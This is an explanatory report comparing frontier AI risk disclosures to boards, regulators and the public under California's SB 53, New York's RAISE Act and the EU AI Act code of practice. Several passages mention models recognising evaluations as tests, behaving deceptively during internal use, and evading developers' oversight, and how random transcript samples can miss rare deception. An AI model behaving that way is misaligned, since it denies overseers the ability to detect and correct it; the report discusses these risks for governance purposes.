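# Board Risk Reports and Mandated Disclosures at Frontier AI Developers

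## Who is told about a frontier model's risks, and why do the accounts differ?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before they release a model, and often while their own staff already use it, they test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and whether it could escape its developer's control. They report the results in some form to their directors, government regulators and the public.

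Until recently, developers decided for themselves how much of this to disclose. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. A framework is a developer's standing document on how it assesses and limits severe risks. Most such practices remain voluntary, but a few jurisdictions have begun to turn them into legal duties: California through SB 53, New York through the RAISE Act, and the European Union through its AI Act and a code of practice that explains how to comply with it. These rules prescribe much of what regulators and the public receive, but far less about the board report, the written account of model risk that management gives to the directors or one of their committees.

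### One test result, several documents

The laws specify the last steps of the reporting process but largely leave the first steps to each company, so the case below is an illustration, not any one developer's procedure.

Suppose an evaluation team runs a human uplift study on a new model. It gives one group of people without laboratory training the model and the internet, and a second group the internet alone. Biologists then score how far each group gets in planning to produce a dangerous pathogen. The group with the model scores higher, but the groups are small and chance could explain the gap. Some of the model's outputs also describe the task as a likely test, which makes it hard to know how the model would behave with a real user. Bengio and colleagues report that this problem has become more common and means that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. The team's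 file contains the protocol, scores and transcripts, and records where the biologists disagreed and which experiments nobody had time to run.

Executives cannot decide much from such a file. They want to know whether the model has reached a threshold in the company's framework, and the team answers in a memo of a few pages, with a line such as "we cannot rule out that the model gives novices meaningful help". In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards after their tests left exactly that possibility open. The memo loses information, because a team could write "cannot rule out" whether it thinks such help is unlikely or probable, and an executive cannot tell which unless the team adds its own estimate.

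Management then writes the board report, which may include a paragraph on the uplift study alongside the launch date, the planned safeguards and a recommendation to proceed. The provisions of SB 53 and the RAISE Act on frameworks and filings do not mention this report, so they leave its length and candour up to the company.

The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose models, gets the fullest version, in a Model Report that signatories of the EU code write for each model. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, the developer must justify in detail why it judged the model's risks acceptable and document the analysis behind that judgement. California and New York officials get less, because neither state's law gives them their own copy of a pre-release assessment. They read the same public transparency report as everybody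 else, which summarises the developer's risk assessments and is due when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. Both states also receive a confidential internal-use summary, by default every three months, which covers assessments of catastrophic risk from the developer's own use of its models.

The public gets the most heavily edited text. Both US laws let a developer redact published documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. In this case it would have good grounds to do so, because the name of the pathogen and the steps at which the model helped most would be useful to someone planning an attack. In the EU, the public may get nothing. Signatories publish summaries only where a model could pose more risk than those already on the EU market. Even then, they publish only as much as is needed to assess or mitigate systemic risk,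 a limit that CSET criticises for shielding companies from outside scrutiny.

Readers can tell when a developer has redacted a document, but not when it has shortened or reworded one. A developer that redacts must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and must keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later compare the two versions. If "we cannot rule out" in a memo becomes "we applied additional safeguards as a precaution" on the website, readers of the website can't see that a doubt was removed. The US laws limit such changes mainly by banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they exempt statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. The statement about precaution is true and would probably be allowed, although a director who had seen the memo would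 know much more than a customer who had seen only the website.

The accounts also arrive at different times. Developers must file internal-use summaries within 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An assessment finished on January 2, 2027 therefore need not reach the state until April 30. Directors may have discussed it in January, while customers would read about the model's risks only if and when the company releases it.

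### What each reader has to do

Some of these differences are reasonable, because the readers have different work to do.

A board of directors oversees a company without running it. Directors approve the largest decisions, question the executives who propose them, and can replace the chief executive if the answers are not good enough. They depend on those same executives for most of their information. Directors use the uplift result to help decide whether to release the model now, release it with tighter safeguards, or wait. To make that choice, they need to know the drawbacks of each option and have an honest account of the company's doubts, including any dissent among the staff. The company's lawyers may hesitate to send such a candid account to a government.

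Officials, who do not choose among those options, need the same information from each company because part of their work is to compare them, unlike a board, which has only one company to consider. The California legislature gave this as a reason for SB 53. In the law's findings, reproduced in AGORA's archive copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature complained that not all developers reported consistently and called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting".

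Disclosure to government is also meant to help officials prepare for emergencies. California's filings go to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, rather than to a consumer or technology regulator. New York's office may pass incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies. A disaster planner reading about the uplift study would care less about the launch date than about what sort of attack to prepare for and how soon.

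In California and New York, one office receives the reports and another, the attorney general's, enforces the rules. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). New York's can seek the same for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated unit for this work on November 17, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). Enforcement lawyers read a filing to identify the company's commitments and check whether it met them. In the EU, the AI Office both receives the reports and enforces the rules.

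The public (customers, outside researchers, journalists, voters) cannot order a developer to do anything, and New York's law creates no private right to sue over violations. Outsiders can compare a company's published framework with its conduct, take their business elsewhere and press legislators for stricter rules. All of this depends on the quality of the published account, which is less detailed than the accounts given to other audiences.

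### The three regimes

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It is a narrower successor to SB 1047, which he vetoed in 2024. The law covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall only on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue, including affiliates, in the preceding calendar year. Smaller developers above the computing threshold must still publish a basic transparency report and report the four kinds of critical safety incident that the law lists. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these thresholds.

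New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same two thresholds. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes that version as closer to California's law than the earlier one was, but still different in important respects. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state. Reports go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office inside the Department of Financial Services. DIGIT's registration portal is already open, and large developers must register by the day the law takes effect. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) notes that Illinois starts a similar regime at the beginning of 2027, with independent audits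 added.

The EU's rules also cover models trained with less compute. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 51*, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, whatever the developer's revenue. A developer may therefore have to report fully to the AI Office on a model that neither state's law covers. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025. The AI Office can enforce them for new models from 2026 and for existing ones from 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Providers have until August 2, 2027 to make models from before August 2025 comply. The code of practice is voluntary. When the Commission published it in July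 2025, Meta declined to sign, while OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic voiced support. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does.

### Catastrophic risk and systemic risk

The American and European regimes also cover different dangers. California and New York define catastrophic risk in nearly identical words and include a numerical threshold, while the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, in the text hosted online by the Future of Life Institute, has none.

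| | Catastrophic risk (California, New York) | Systemic risk (EU) |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | A foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | A significant impact on the EU market, through a model's reach or its actual or foreseeable harms, which can spread at scale |
| Harms that count | Death, serious injury, loss of or damage to property | Harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole |
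| What the model does | Gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; evades its developer's or user's control | Anything specific to the most capable models. The code always requires assessment of four risks: such weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation |
| Exclusions | Information already public in similar form; lawful federal activity; harm to which the model did not materially contribute | No comparable list in the definition |

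The uplift study falls under both headings, but some other findings do not. If a test showed that a model was very good at changing people's political views by deceiving them, the finding would count as harmful manipulation, which a signatory of the code must assess, but it would match none of the three kinds of conduct in the US definition. The US clause on cyberattacks covers attacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight, so it would seem to exclude an attack in which a criminal directs the model at each step, even if the damage ran to billions. In CSET's account, the code's category of cyber offence has no such condition.

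A developer could thus give EU regulators several pages on a danger and file nothing about it with California regulators, without misleading anyone. Its directors presumably need to hear about the danger either way, since it could lead to a lawsuit or a collapse in customers' trust regardless of which statutory definition applies.

### Models at work before release

The US laws define "deploy" but do not directly define "internal use". To deploy a model is to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, so internal use is essentially the developer's own staff and systems running the model. Giving a model to an outside laboratory mainly for testing is not deployment either.

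The distinction matters because deployment triggers the transparency report. A company might use a new model for months to write code and help with research before releasing it to customers, and might never release it. During that time the model may have access to the company's systems, perhaps including those that hold its weights, the trained parameters needed to copy it. The company may not yet have put in place the filters it builds for customers. If the model behaved deceptively, employees would be the first people able to notice, and the public would have no document to check for it.

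Both states address this gap in two ways. A large developer's framework must cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight of it. State officials also regularly learn, in confidence, what the developer has found through the internal-use summary. Both laws exempt these summaries from public-records requests. In the EU, the AI Act's recitals exempt ordinary general-purpose models from the rules when a company uses them only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. This exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

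For a model still in internal use, the directors and a handful of officials may be the only people outside management who have a written account of its risks. These accounts differ, and company staff wrote them for different purposes, perhaps months apart. A developer could try to avoid these differences by writing a single internal risk report and basing every other document on it. Can one report serve directors, three sets of regulators and the public? If the accounts still differ, what are the consequences for the company, its directors and the people the rules are meant to protect?

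## What must developers report under the California and New York laws?

California and New York require large frontier developers to produce the same three routine documents: a published framework, a transparency report for each new model, and a confidential internal-use summary.

Much of the wording is also the same, because New York's legislature rewrote the RAISE Act in early 2026 using SB 53 as a model. Governor Hochul had negotiated the changes when she signed the first version in December 2025. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The rewrite adopted California's definitions and most of its reporting clauses, though some of these are also not very specific.

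In the press release on that signing, EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, Hochul described "a unified benchmark" for the two states, while Assembly Member Alex Bores said New York's law went beyond SB 53 "in significant ways". Both were partly right, because the two states require nearly identical documents but New York gives its officials more power over them.

### The framework

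A large frontier developer must write a framework, put it into practice, comply with it and publish it on its website. Under both laws the framework covers ten subjects:

1. how the developer uses national and international standards and industry best practice
2. the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how the developer tests for them
3. the safeguards it applies in response to those tests
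4. how it reviews the tests and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house
5. its use of outside parties to assess risks and safeguards
6. when it updates the framework, and when it considers a model modified enough to need a new transparency report
7. how it protects the weights of unreleased models
8. how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents
9. the internal governance that ensures all this happens
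10. how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

The company chooses its own thresholds, safeguards and evaluators. SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures", according to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a September hearing. The committee reads the law as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risk. On that reading, a company could cover the fifth subject by stating that it uses no outside evaluators.

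SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while the final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A sentence such as "we seek outside evaluation where appropriate" describes an approach but would probably not be enough in New York, where the developer would presumably also have to say who evaluates the model, at what stage and with what access. A company that publishes one framework for both states will have to write it to New York's standard.

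More detail also means more legal exposure, because either state's attorney general can seek penalties from a large developer that breaks its own framework. Suppose one company promises two outside evaluations before it releases any model that crosses its biological threshold, and another promises "appropriate outside input". If both release such a model after a single outside evaluation, the first has broken its framework and the second probably hasn't. This gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague, while New York requires detail. Details written for New York may also increase a company's exposure in California, where the attorney general can enforce the same document.

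A company can change a promise in its framework without anyone's approval. Both laws require it to review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The public may therefore learn of a loosened threshold up to 30 days after the change, possibly after the company has released a model under the new threshold.

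None of the ten subjects mentions directors. The items on release decisions and internal governance come closest, but a developer could answer both by describing a committee of executives. If a developer's framework says that the board will review every risk assessment before release, however, that promise becomes enforceable like any other, and reporting to the board becomes a legal obligation even though neither statute requires it.

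### The transparency report

Even smaller frontier developers, those with revenue below $500 million, must publish a basic transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. The report gives the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, supported languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. None of these items concerns catastrophic risk, so smaller developers can meet this duty without discussing dangers such as biological weapons.

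Large developers must add summaries of:

- the catastrophic-risk assessments they carried out under their framework
- the results
- how far outside evaluators were involved
- any other steps they took to apply the framework to the model

They may put all of this in a system card or model card, the technical documents that developers publish alongside a new model.

The company might summarize the uplift study described earlier in one paragraph. It would report that it tested whether the model helps novices plan to produce a pathogen, that the test could not rule out meaningful help, that outside biologists scored the plans, and that it added the safeguards its framework required. The laws require results as well as assessments, so the company would have to include the result, but it could omit the group sizes, the scores and the disagreement among the biologists. New York's phrase "in detail"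 applies to the framework, not to this report. California encourages but does not require developers to match or exceed industry best practice in their transparency reports, and New York's act has no such provision.

The duty also covers only assessments that the framework calls for. The required summaries need not include a danger that researchers find by accident or in an experiment outside the framework.

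Neither law requires a developer to update its report when it learns something new about an unchanged model. Suppose the company repeats the uplift study with larger groups three months after release and finds that the model clearly helps. Directors might hear within days, but the public report could stay the same until the next substantial modification, and the company's own framework determines what counts as substantial. The company could not safely keep repeating its earlier claims, but it would have no routine duty to replace them.

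### The internal-use summary

The laws are least specific about models used inside the company. SB 53, in AGORA's copy, requires a large developer to summarise for the state "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use". New York's act uses the same words. Neither law lists what the summary must contain, sets a minimum length or provides a template. Both are more specific about reports of critical safety incidents, which must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description and whether the incident involved internal use.

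A developer could try to satisfy the duty with one sentence: "This quarter we assessed one model in internal use under our framework and judged the risk acceptable." A useful summary would name the model and the systems it can reach, and describe the tests, their results and the company's remaining doubts. Officials could argue that the single sentence is not a summary, and both states can penalise a large developer that fails to send a "compliant" document. But they would have trouble proving that the document is inadequate, because the statute sets no standard for what it must contain.

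The word "any" means that the developer must summarise whatever assessments it makes, but this clause does not require it to make one. That duty comes indirectly from the framework. The developer must explain there how it assesses risk from internal use, and must follow what the framework says. If the framework provides for one such assessment a year, the developer may have nothing to summarise in the other three quarters.

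Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have made these assessments public. Late amendments replaced public disclosure with confidential summaries, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The legislature justified this in the law's closing findings by saying that publication could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The law specifies less detail for the confidential summaries than for public disclosures, although confidential readers could safely receive more.

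The two states also differ on timing. A developer in California can replace the three-month filing schedule with another "reasonable" one by informing the office in writing, while in New York the office must agree to the change. A company might therefore file twice a year in California and four times a year in New York, so California's latest report would sometimes be older than New York's.

Both offices must restrict access to the internal-use summaries. They must review incident reports but have no express duty to review the summaries. New York's office must consider passing the summaries to the attorney general, so a developer should assume that enforcement lawyers may read what it sends there. California's SB 53 authorises officials to pass incident reports and employee disclosures to other parts of government, but that clause does not mention internal-use summaries.

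New York's confidentiality clause also seems to contain a drafting error. It exempts from public-records requests any report on internal use made under section 1421 of the act, but the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. SB 53 puts the equivalent duty in the same section as the other transparency requirements, so New York's drafters may have moved the duty and kept the old reference. A court would probably apply the exemption as the legislature evidently intended, but a company worried about disclosure would want the reference corrected.

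### What New York adds

New York also requires large developers to register, which California does not. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement gives the company's names, its addresses and three contacts, the first of whom must handle inquiries from officials. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did in the previous five years. For a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50 percent. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes owners.

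Officials learn nothing from this about a model's risks, but they do learn which companies should be sending reports. Unlike SB 53, the New York law requires the office to publish a list of the companies that have filed, so outsiders will be able to see which companies accept that the law covers them.

The fee covers all the costs of administering the act. Developers pay it in "pro rata shares", but the act does not specify whether the office should divide the costs by revenue, computing power or the number of companies.

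New York's new office, DIGIT, could change what developers must report. It may adopt regulations to implement the act and may consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as information after an incident or direct submission of frameworks. It could presumably also specify what an internal-use summary must contain. In California, similar changes would mostly need a new law. The Office of Emergency Services can make rules that accept a federal standard in place of the state's incident reporting, but SB 53 gives it no general power to expand the other documents. The legislature also removed a proposed power for the attorney general to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers.

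| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | How the developer "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten |
| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Quarterly, or another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | Quarterly, or another reasonable schedule that the office agrees to |
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement on ownership and contacts |
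| Fee for supervision | None | Shared among large developers |
| New reporting requirements | Mostly need legislation | The office may adopt them as rules |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

### False statements and redactions

No frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their framework. The ban is not limited to required documents, so it seems to cover press interviews and blog posts as well as transparency reports.

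The good-faith exception protects a statement only if it was also reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a company announces that its model gives novices no meaningful help with biological weapons, and this turns out to be false. If the claim rested on a sound study by the company's evaluators, the exception should protect it. But suppose the executive who approved the announcement sincerely believed it and had not read a memo in which the evaluators said they could not rule out such help. The company might then show good faith but would struggle to show that the statement was reasonable. Internal documents, including the board report, would be the natural evidence on both points.

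According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California legislature added the exception late in the process to address opponents' concerns. The same amendments also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

Developers may redact the frameworks and transparency reports they publish, but only where "necessary" to protect one of the interests described earlier, such as trade secrets or public safety, or to comply with another law. No official approves redactions in advance. In Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, a lawyer named Agarwal predicted that companies would redact frameworks more heavily than transparency reports, because frameworks deal more with risk assessment and cybersecurity. If so, readers could lose some of the detail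 that New York's wording is meant to provide.

The redaction clause does not cover the internal-use summary, which the developer sends to the state in confidence. A developer that wants to withhold something from the state must leave it out of the summary, and no rule requires it to note the omission.

The five-year retention duty covers only material a developer has redacted, and neither law requires developers to keep the test files behind a report. Neither law expressly lets officials demand the unredacted text, either. According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, the version New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to make unredacted safety protocols available to the state's homeland security division and the attorney general, and to pay for an independent audit every year. The final act has neither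 requirement. An attorney general who wanted the redacted text would presumably have to obtain it through an ordinary investigation.

### Penalties

Under both laws, the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties when a large developer fails to publish or send a compliant document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or doesn't follow its own framework. Smaller frontier developers must publish the basic transparency report, report incidents and avoid false statements, but the penalty clauses don't cover them.

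The penalties are modest for large developers. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company above the $500 million threshold. The total could grow if a court counted each misleading sentence or late filing as a separate violation, but neither law specifies how to count violations. Under both laws, the amount depends on the severity of the violation.

New York's office can itself impose a separate penalty, after notice and a hearing, on a company that operates without a current disclosure statement or submits false information in one. The penalty is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, plus any fee the company owes. The more serious consequence may be that a company without a current statement has no right to operate its model in New York, though the act does not explain how the office would stop it.

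### The laws at the end of 2026

New York has set up most of its administration for the RAISE Act in the last few months before the act takes effect. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported the first full-time appointment at DIGIT, the state's AI oversight office, on September 21. Marc Gilman was hired as deputy director for the RAISE Act, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. Other Department of Financial Services staff were already working on the law, and the state planned more appointments in the following weeks and months. The registration portal opened on November 10, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). A spokeswoman would not explain how the state would act against companies that fail to register.

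Internal-use summaries are due 30 days after the end of a quarter under department guidance, which the office could change more easily than a regulation. National Law Review advises developers to confirm which reporting period applies to them. The act does not specify whether a company owes a summary in January 2027 for the last quarter of 2026, when the law was not yet in force.

Hochul has also opened a research centre at Binghamton University that will test advanced models and help DIGIT review frameworks. According to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. If so, it could compare a framework with a transparency report but could not check either against an internal-use summary.

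California's law has been in force for almost a year, but outsiders have few ways to see how its confidential reporting works. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to set up a channel for internal-use summaries but sets no deadline. From January 1, 2027, the office must send the legislature and governor an annual anonymised report on the incidents it has reviewed. The report need not cover the summaries, so even the number received may stay unknown. The attorney general has been able to seek penalties since January 2026, and it is unclear whether he has done so. Any lawsuit would be public, though an inquiry might not be if it ended with the company correcting a document.

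Both laws also face opposition from the federal government. On December 11, 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". States that do not comply risk losing broadband funding that Congress has approved, according to Government Technology. Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026) notes that the order also directs agencies to recommend legislation to override state AI laws.

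An executive order cannot repeal a state law. To override one, the administration needs Congress to pass a statute or a court to find the law invalid. Despite the threat, New York finalised its act three months later and opened its portal in November. In September 2026, Hochul was still criticising Republican leaders in Congress for leaving Washington without acting on AI safety.

By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. A narrower federal rule on incidents would have less effect. Both states can accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard in place of their own incident reporting, but neither law offers a similar substitute for frameworks, transparency reports or internal-use summaries.

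## What must developers tell the EU AI Office?

Developers that sign the EU code of practice give the AI Office far more information than California or New York receives. Officials get the test results, the reasons for releasing the model and the company's plans for the next six months, with almost no redactions. But signing the code is voluntary, and the AI Act itself is much less specific about what developers must report.

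### The law and the code

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to every company that places a model with systemic risk on the EU market. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the company must test the model, including by looking for ways to misuse it, and must assess and reduce its risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware from cyberattack. Article 55 does not mention a Model Report, but the code turns these general duties into documents with set contents and deadlines.

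The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to show compliance. Signing should mean less paperwork and more legal certainty than other methods, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. *AI Act*, a summary by the law firm UGGC Avocats, goes further and describes a "presumption of compliance". But Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, who drafted the safety chapter, warn in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A company could file every document on time and still break the Act if its safeguards didn't work.

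In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 signatories to the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The safety chapter is relevant only to the few signatories whose models pose systemic risk. xAI, which develops Grok, signed only that chapter and complained of "overreach" in the rest of the code, according to TechInformed. Meta has not signed, and argued in 2025 that the code restricts innovation (Euronews, 2025). DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the largest Chinese developers, are not on the list.

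Companies that show compliance in other ways can't ignore the code, because it also informs how the Commission judges their alternatives, according to *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report from the AI governance research centre GovAI. Meta's safest course would probably be to compare its practices with the code, measure by measure, and explain each difference. Non-signatories may also get closer attention. When the Commission endorsed the code, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

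### The framework comes first

The AI Office learns about a model before it receives the Model Report. A developer must notify the Commission when a model meets the conditions for systemic risk. A signatory must then approve its framework within four weeks of that notice and at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval, so officials should have the framework about a week before launch.

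The EU framework covers many of the same topics as the American ones but requires more precision in places. For the four risks that every signatory must assess, the developer must set measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must also estimate when one of its models will pass the highest tier that any of them has reached so far, and explain its assumptions. For example, a developer might forecast that within 12 to 18 months one of its models will give trained biologists substantial help with a weapon. Neither state's law requires such a forecast.

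Some frameworks also contain a "marginal-risk" clause, which lets a developer consider going further if a competitor has already released a potentially unsafe system. The AI Office chairs a taskforce that helps signatories apply the code consistently. At the taskforce's meeting on July 17, 2026, the Office told signatories to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

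At least once a year, signatories must assess whether their framework is still adequate and whether they have followed it. The assessment must list any departures from the framework and the reasons for them. Officials would find this list useful, but the code requires signatories to send the AI Office only the framework and its updates, so the office would have to ask for the assessment. A diligent board would presumably want to see it every year.

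### What goes into a Model Report

The report starts by describing the model's architecture, its abilities and tendencies, how the company trained it and how it differs from the company's other models. The developer must describe the model's past and expected uses, including any use in building, overseeing or testing other models. In the American states, some of this would appear only in the confidential internal-use summary, if at all. The developer must also supply the principles the model should follow and its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user types anything.

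The developer must next justify in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. It compares the model with the tiers in its framework and leaves a safety margin. The margin must allow for the chance that the model becomes more capable after the tests, that the tests missed some of its abilities, or that users get around the safeguards. After the inconclusive uplift study described earlier, a developer could build in a margin by acting as if the model had crossed the threshold. The code requires only that the margin be "appropriate" to the risk and does not fix its size.

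The developer must also name the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail. If its case depends on a filter that blocks questions about pathogens, one such condition would be that users find a reliable way past the filter. The developer must update the report if the condition occurs. This gives companies a reason to write vague conditions, because precise ones make it easier for officials to show later that a company should have updated its report.

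The report must describe how the company decided to proceed and whether governments, outside evaluators or other external parties influenced the decision. If directors approved the release, an honest description would presumably include their approval and any conditions they set. The code does not require the company to attach the board report or the minutes.

The evidence takes up the most space. The developer must provide all results that matter for understanding the risks, and for each relevant evaluation it must give:

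- how it ran and scored the test, and what it did to bring out the model's full abilities
- how the scores compare with those of humans, where that makes sense, and across versions of the model
- at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs
- any other transcripts that materially affect the understanding of a risk

For the uplift study, the AI Office would thus learn how large the two groups were, how the biologists scored the plans and how the groups compared. It should also receive the transcripts in which the model described the task as probably a test, because they affect how far anyone can trust the result. The AI Office would then know much more about the study than a director who had read one paragraph about it.

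Random samples stop a developer from choosing only flattering transcripts, but five are too few to reliably reveal rare behaviour. If a model behaves deceptively in one transcript out of ten, five random samples have a 41 percent chance of including at least one example. If it does so in one out of a hundred, the chance is about 5 percent, and an official would need about 300 samples for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. The AI Office can request more samples, but it would need some reason to suspect a problem. Officials mostly depend on the developer to notice rare behaviour and include the relevant transcripts.

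The report must also describe the access and resources that evaluators had, so that officials can judge how thorough the tests were. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. If a team had only four days to test for biological risks before a launch, the developer should say so in the report.

The developer must list all its safeguards and their limitations. One limitation Samwald and colleagues describe is that training a model on examples of bad behaviour can make later instances of that behaviour harder to spot. The developer must also name the attackers it wants to keep out and explain how its security measures would stop them.

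Signatories must normally also have independent outside evaluators test the model. They may skip this if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already met the code's conditions, or if they searched early and could not find anyone qualified. They must justify using either exception. When outside evaluators test the model, signatories must explain why they chose them and include any available reports, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. The evaluators keep control over the publication of their findings.

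In the last parts of the report, the developer must outline the techniques it plans to use to improve the model over the next six months, how future models may differ, and what new safeguards it intends to add. It must also disclose developments that could change the risks more widely, such as a much cheaper training method or a model whose written reasoning people find harder to follow. Some of this information would be valuable to competitors, and many boards would discuss it as business strategy rather than safety. Under the code, the AI Office should treat such plans as subject to change, so a developer does not mislead the office simply by dropping one later.

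Smaller companies may give less detail where they lack the staff for more.

### When the report is due

| Event | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| It places a model on the EU market | Give the AI Office the Model Report by then |
| It needs more time and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith | Send an interim report without delay and the full report up to 15 business days late |
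| It makes a deliberate change that materially undermines its justification | Finish a new assessment and update the report before releasing the change |
| Something else materially undermines its justification | Update the report within a "reasonable" time |
| Six months pass and the model is among its most capable on the market | Update the report, unless an exception applies |
| It approves an update | Give the AI Office access within five business days |

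The AI Office does not approve models before release. A developer could send several hundred pages on launch day, when customers would already be using the model. If it uses the 15-day extension, officials may wait three weeks for the test results, because the interim report need only contain the justification, the account of the decision and the wider developments. In the uplift case, they would read why the company thought the risk acceptable before they could check the study behind that judgement.

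A developer can skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report, if the developer will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every systemic risk. Even then, the developer must still update a report when new evidence undermines it.

The EU code would require an update if a second, larger uplift study showed that the model clearly helps novices, because that result would suggest that the earlier assessment was materially wrong. The American laws would let a transparency report stand in the same situation. Under the EU code, a serious incident can also trigger an update, in addition to a separate incident report due within two to 15 days.

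### Who starts the five-day clock?

The deadline for sending an update depends on the company's own approval procedure. Samwald and colleagues define a "confirmed" document as one that "has received required approvals under the applicable governance procedures". The five business days begin only after those approvals, however long the company has known about the problem.

Suppose the company finishes the second uplift study on March 1, 2027 and drafts an update by March 15. If its head of safety can approve the update and does so on March 16, the AI Office must have access by March 23. If the company's rules require approval from a board committee that next meets on April 20, the deadline moves to April 27, five weeks later.

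The requirement to complete updates within a "reasonable" time limits this delay. A company would struggle to defend a five-week wait for a routine meeting if its evaluators had found that the model could help someone make a weapon. But the code does not define "reasonable", and the company can also ask for the 15-day extension when it updates a report.

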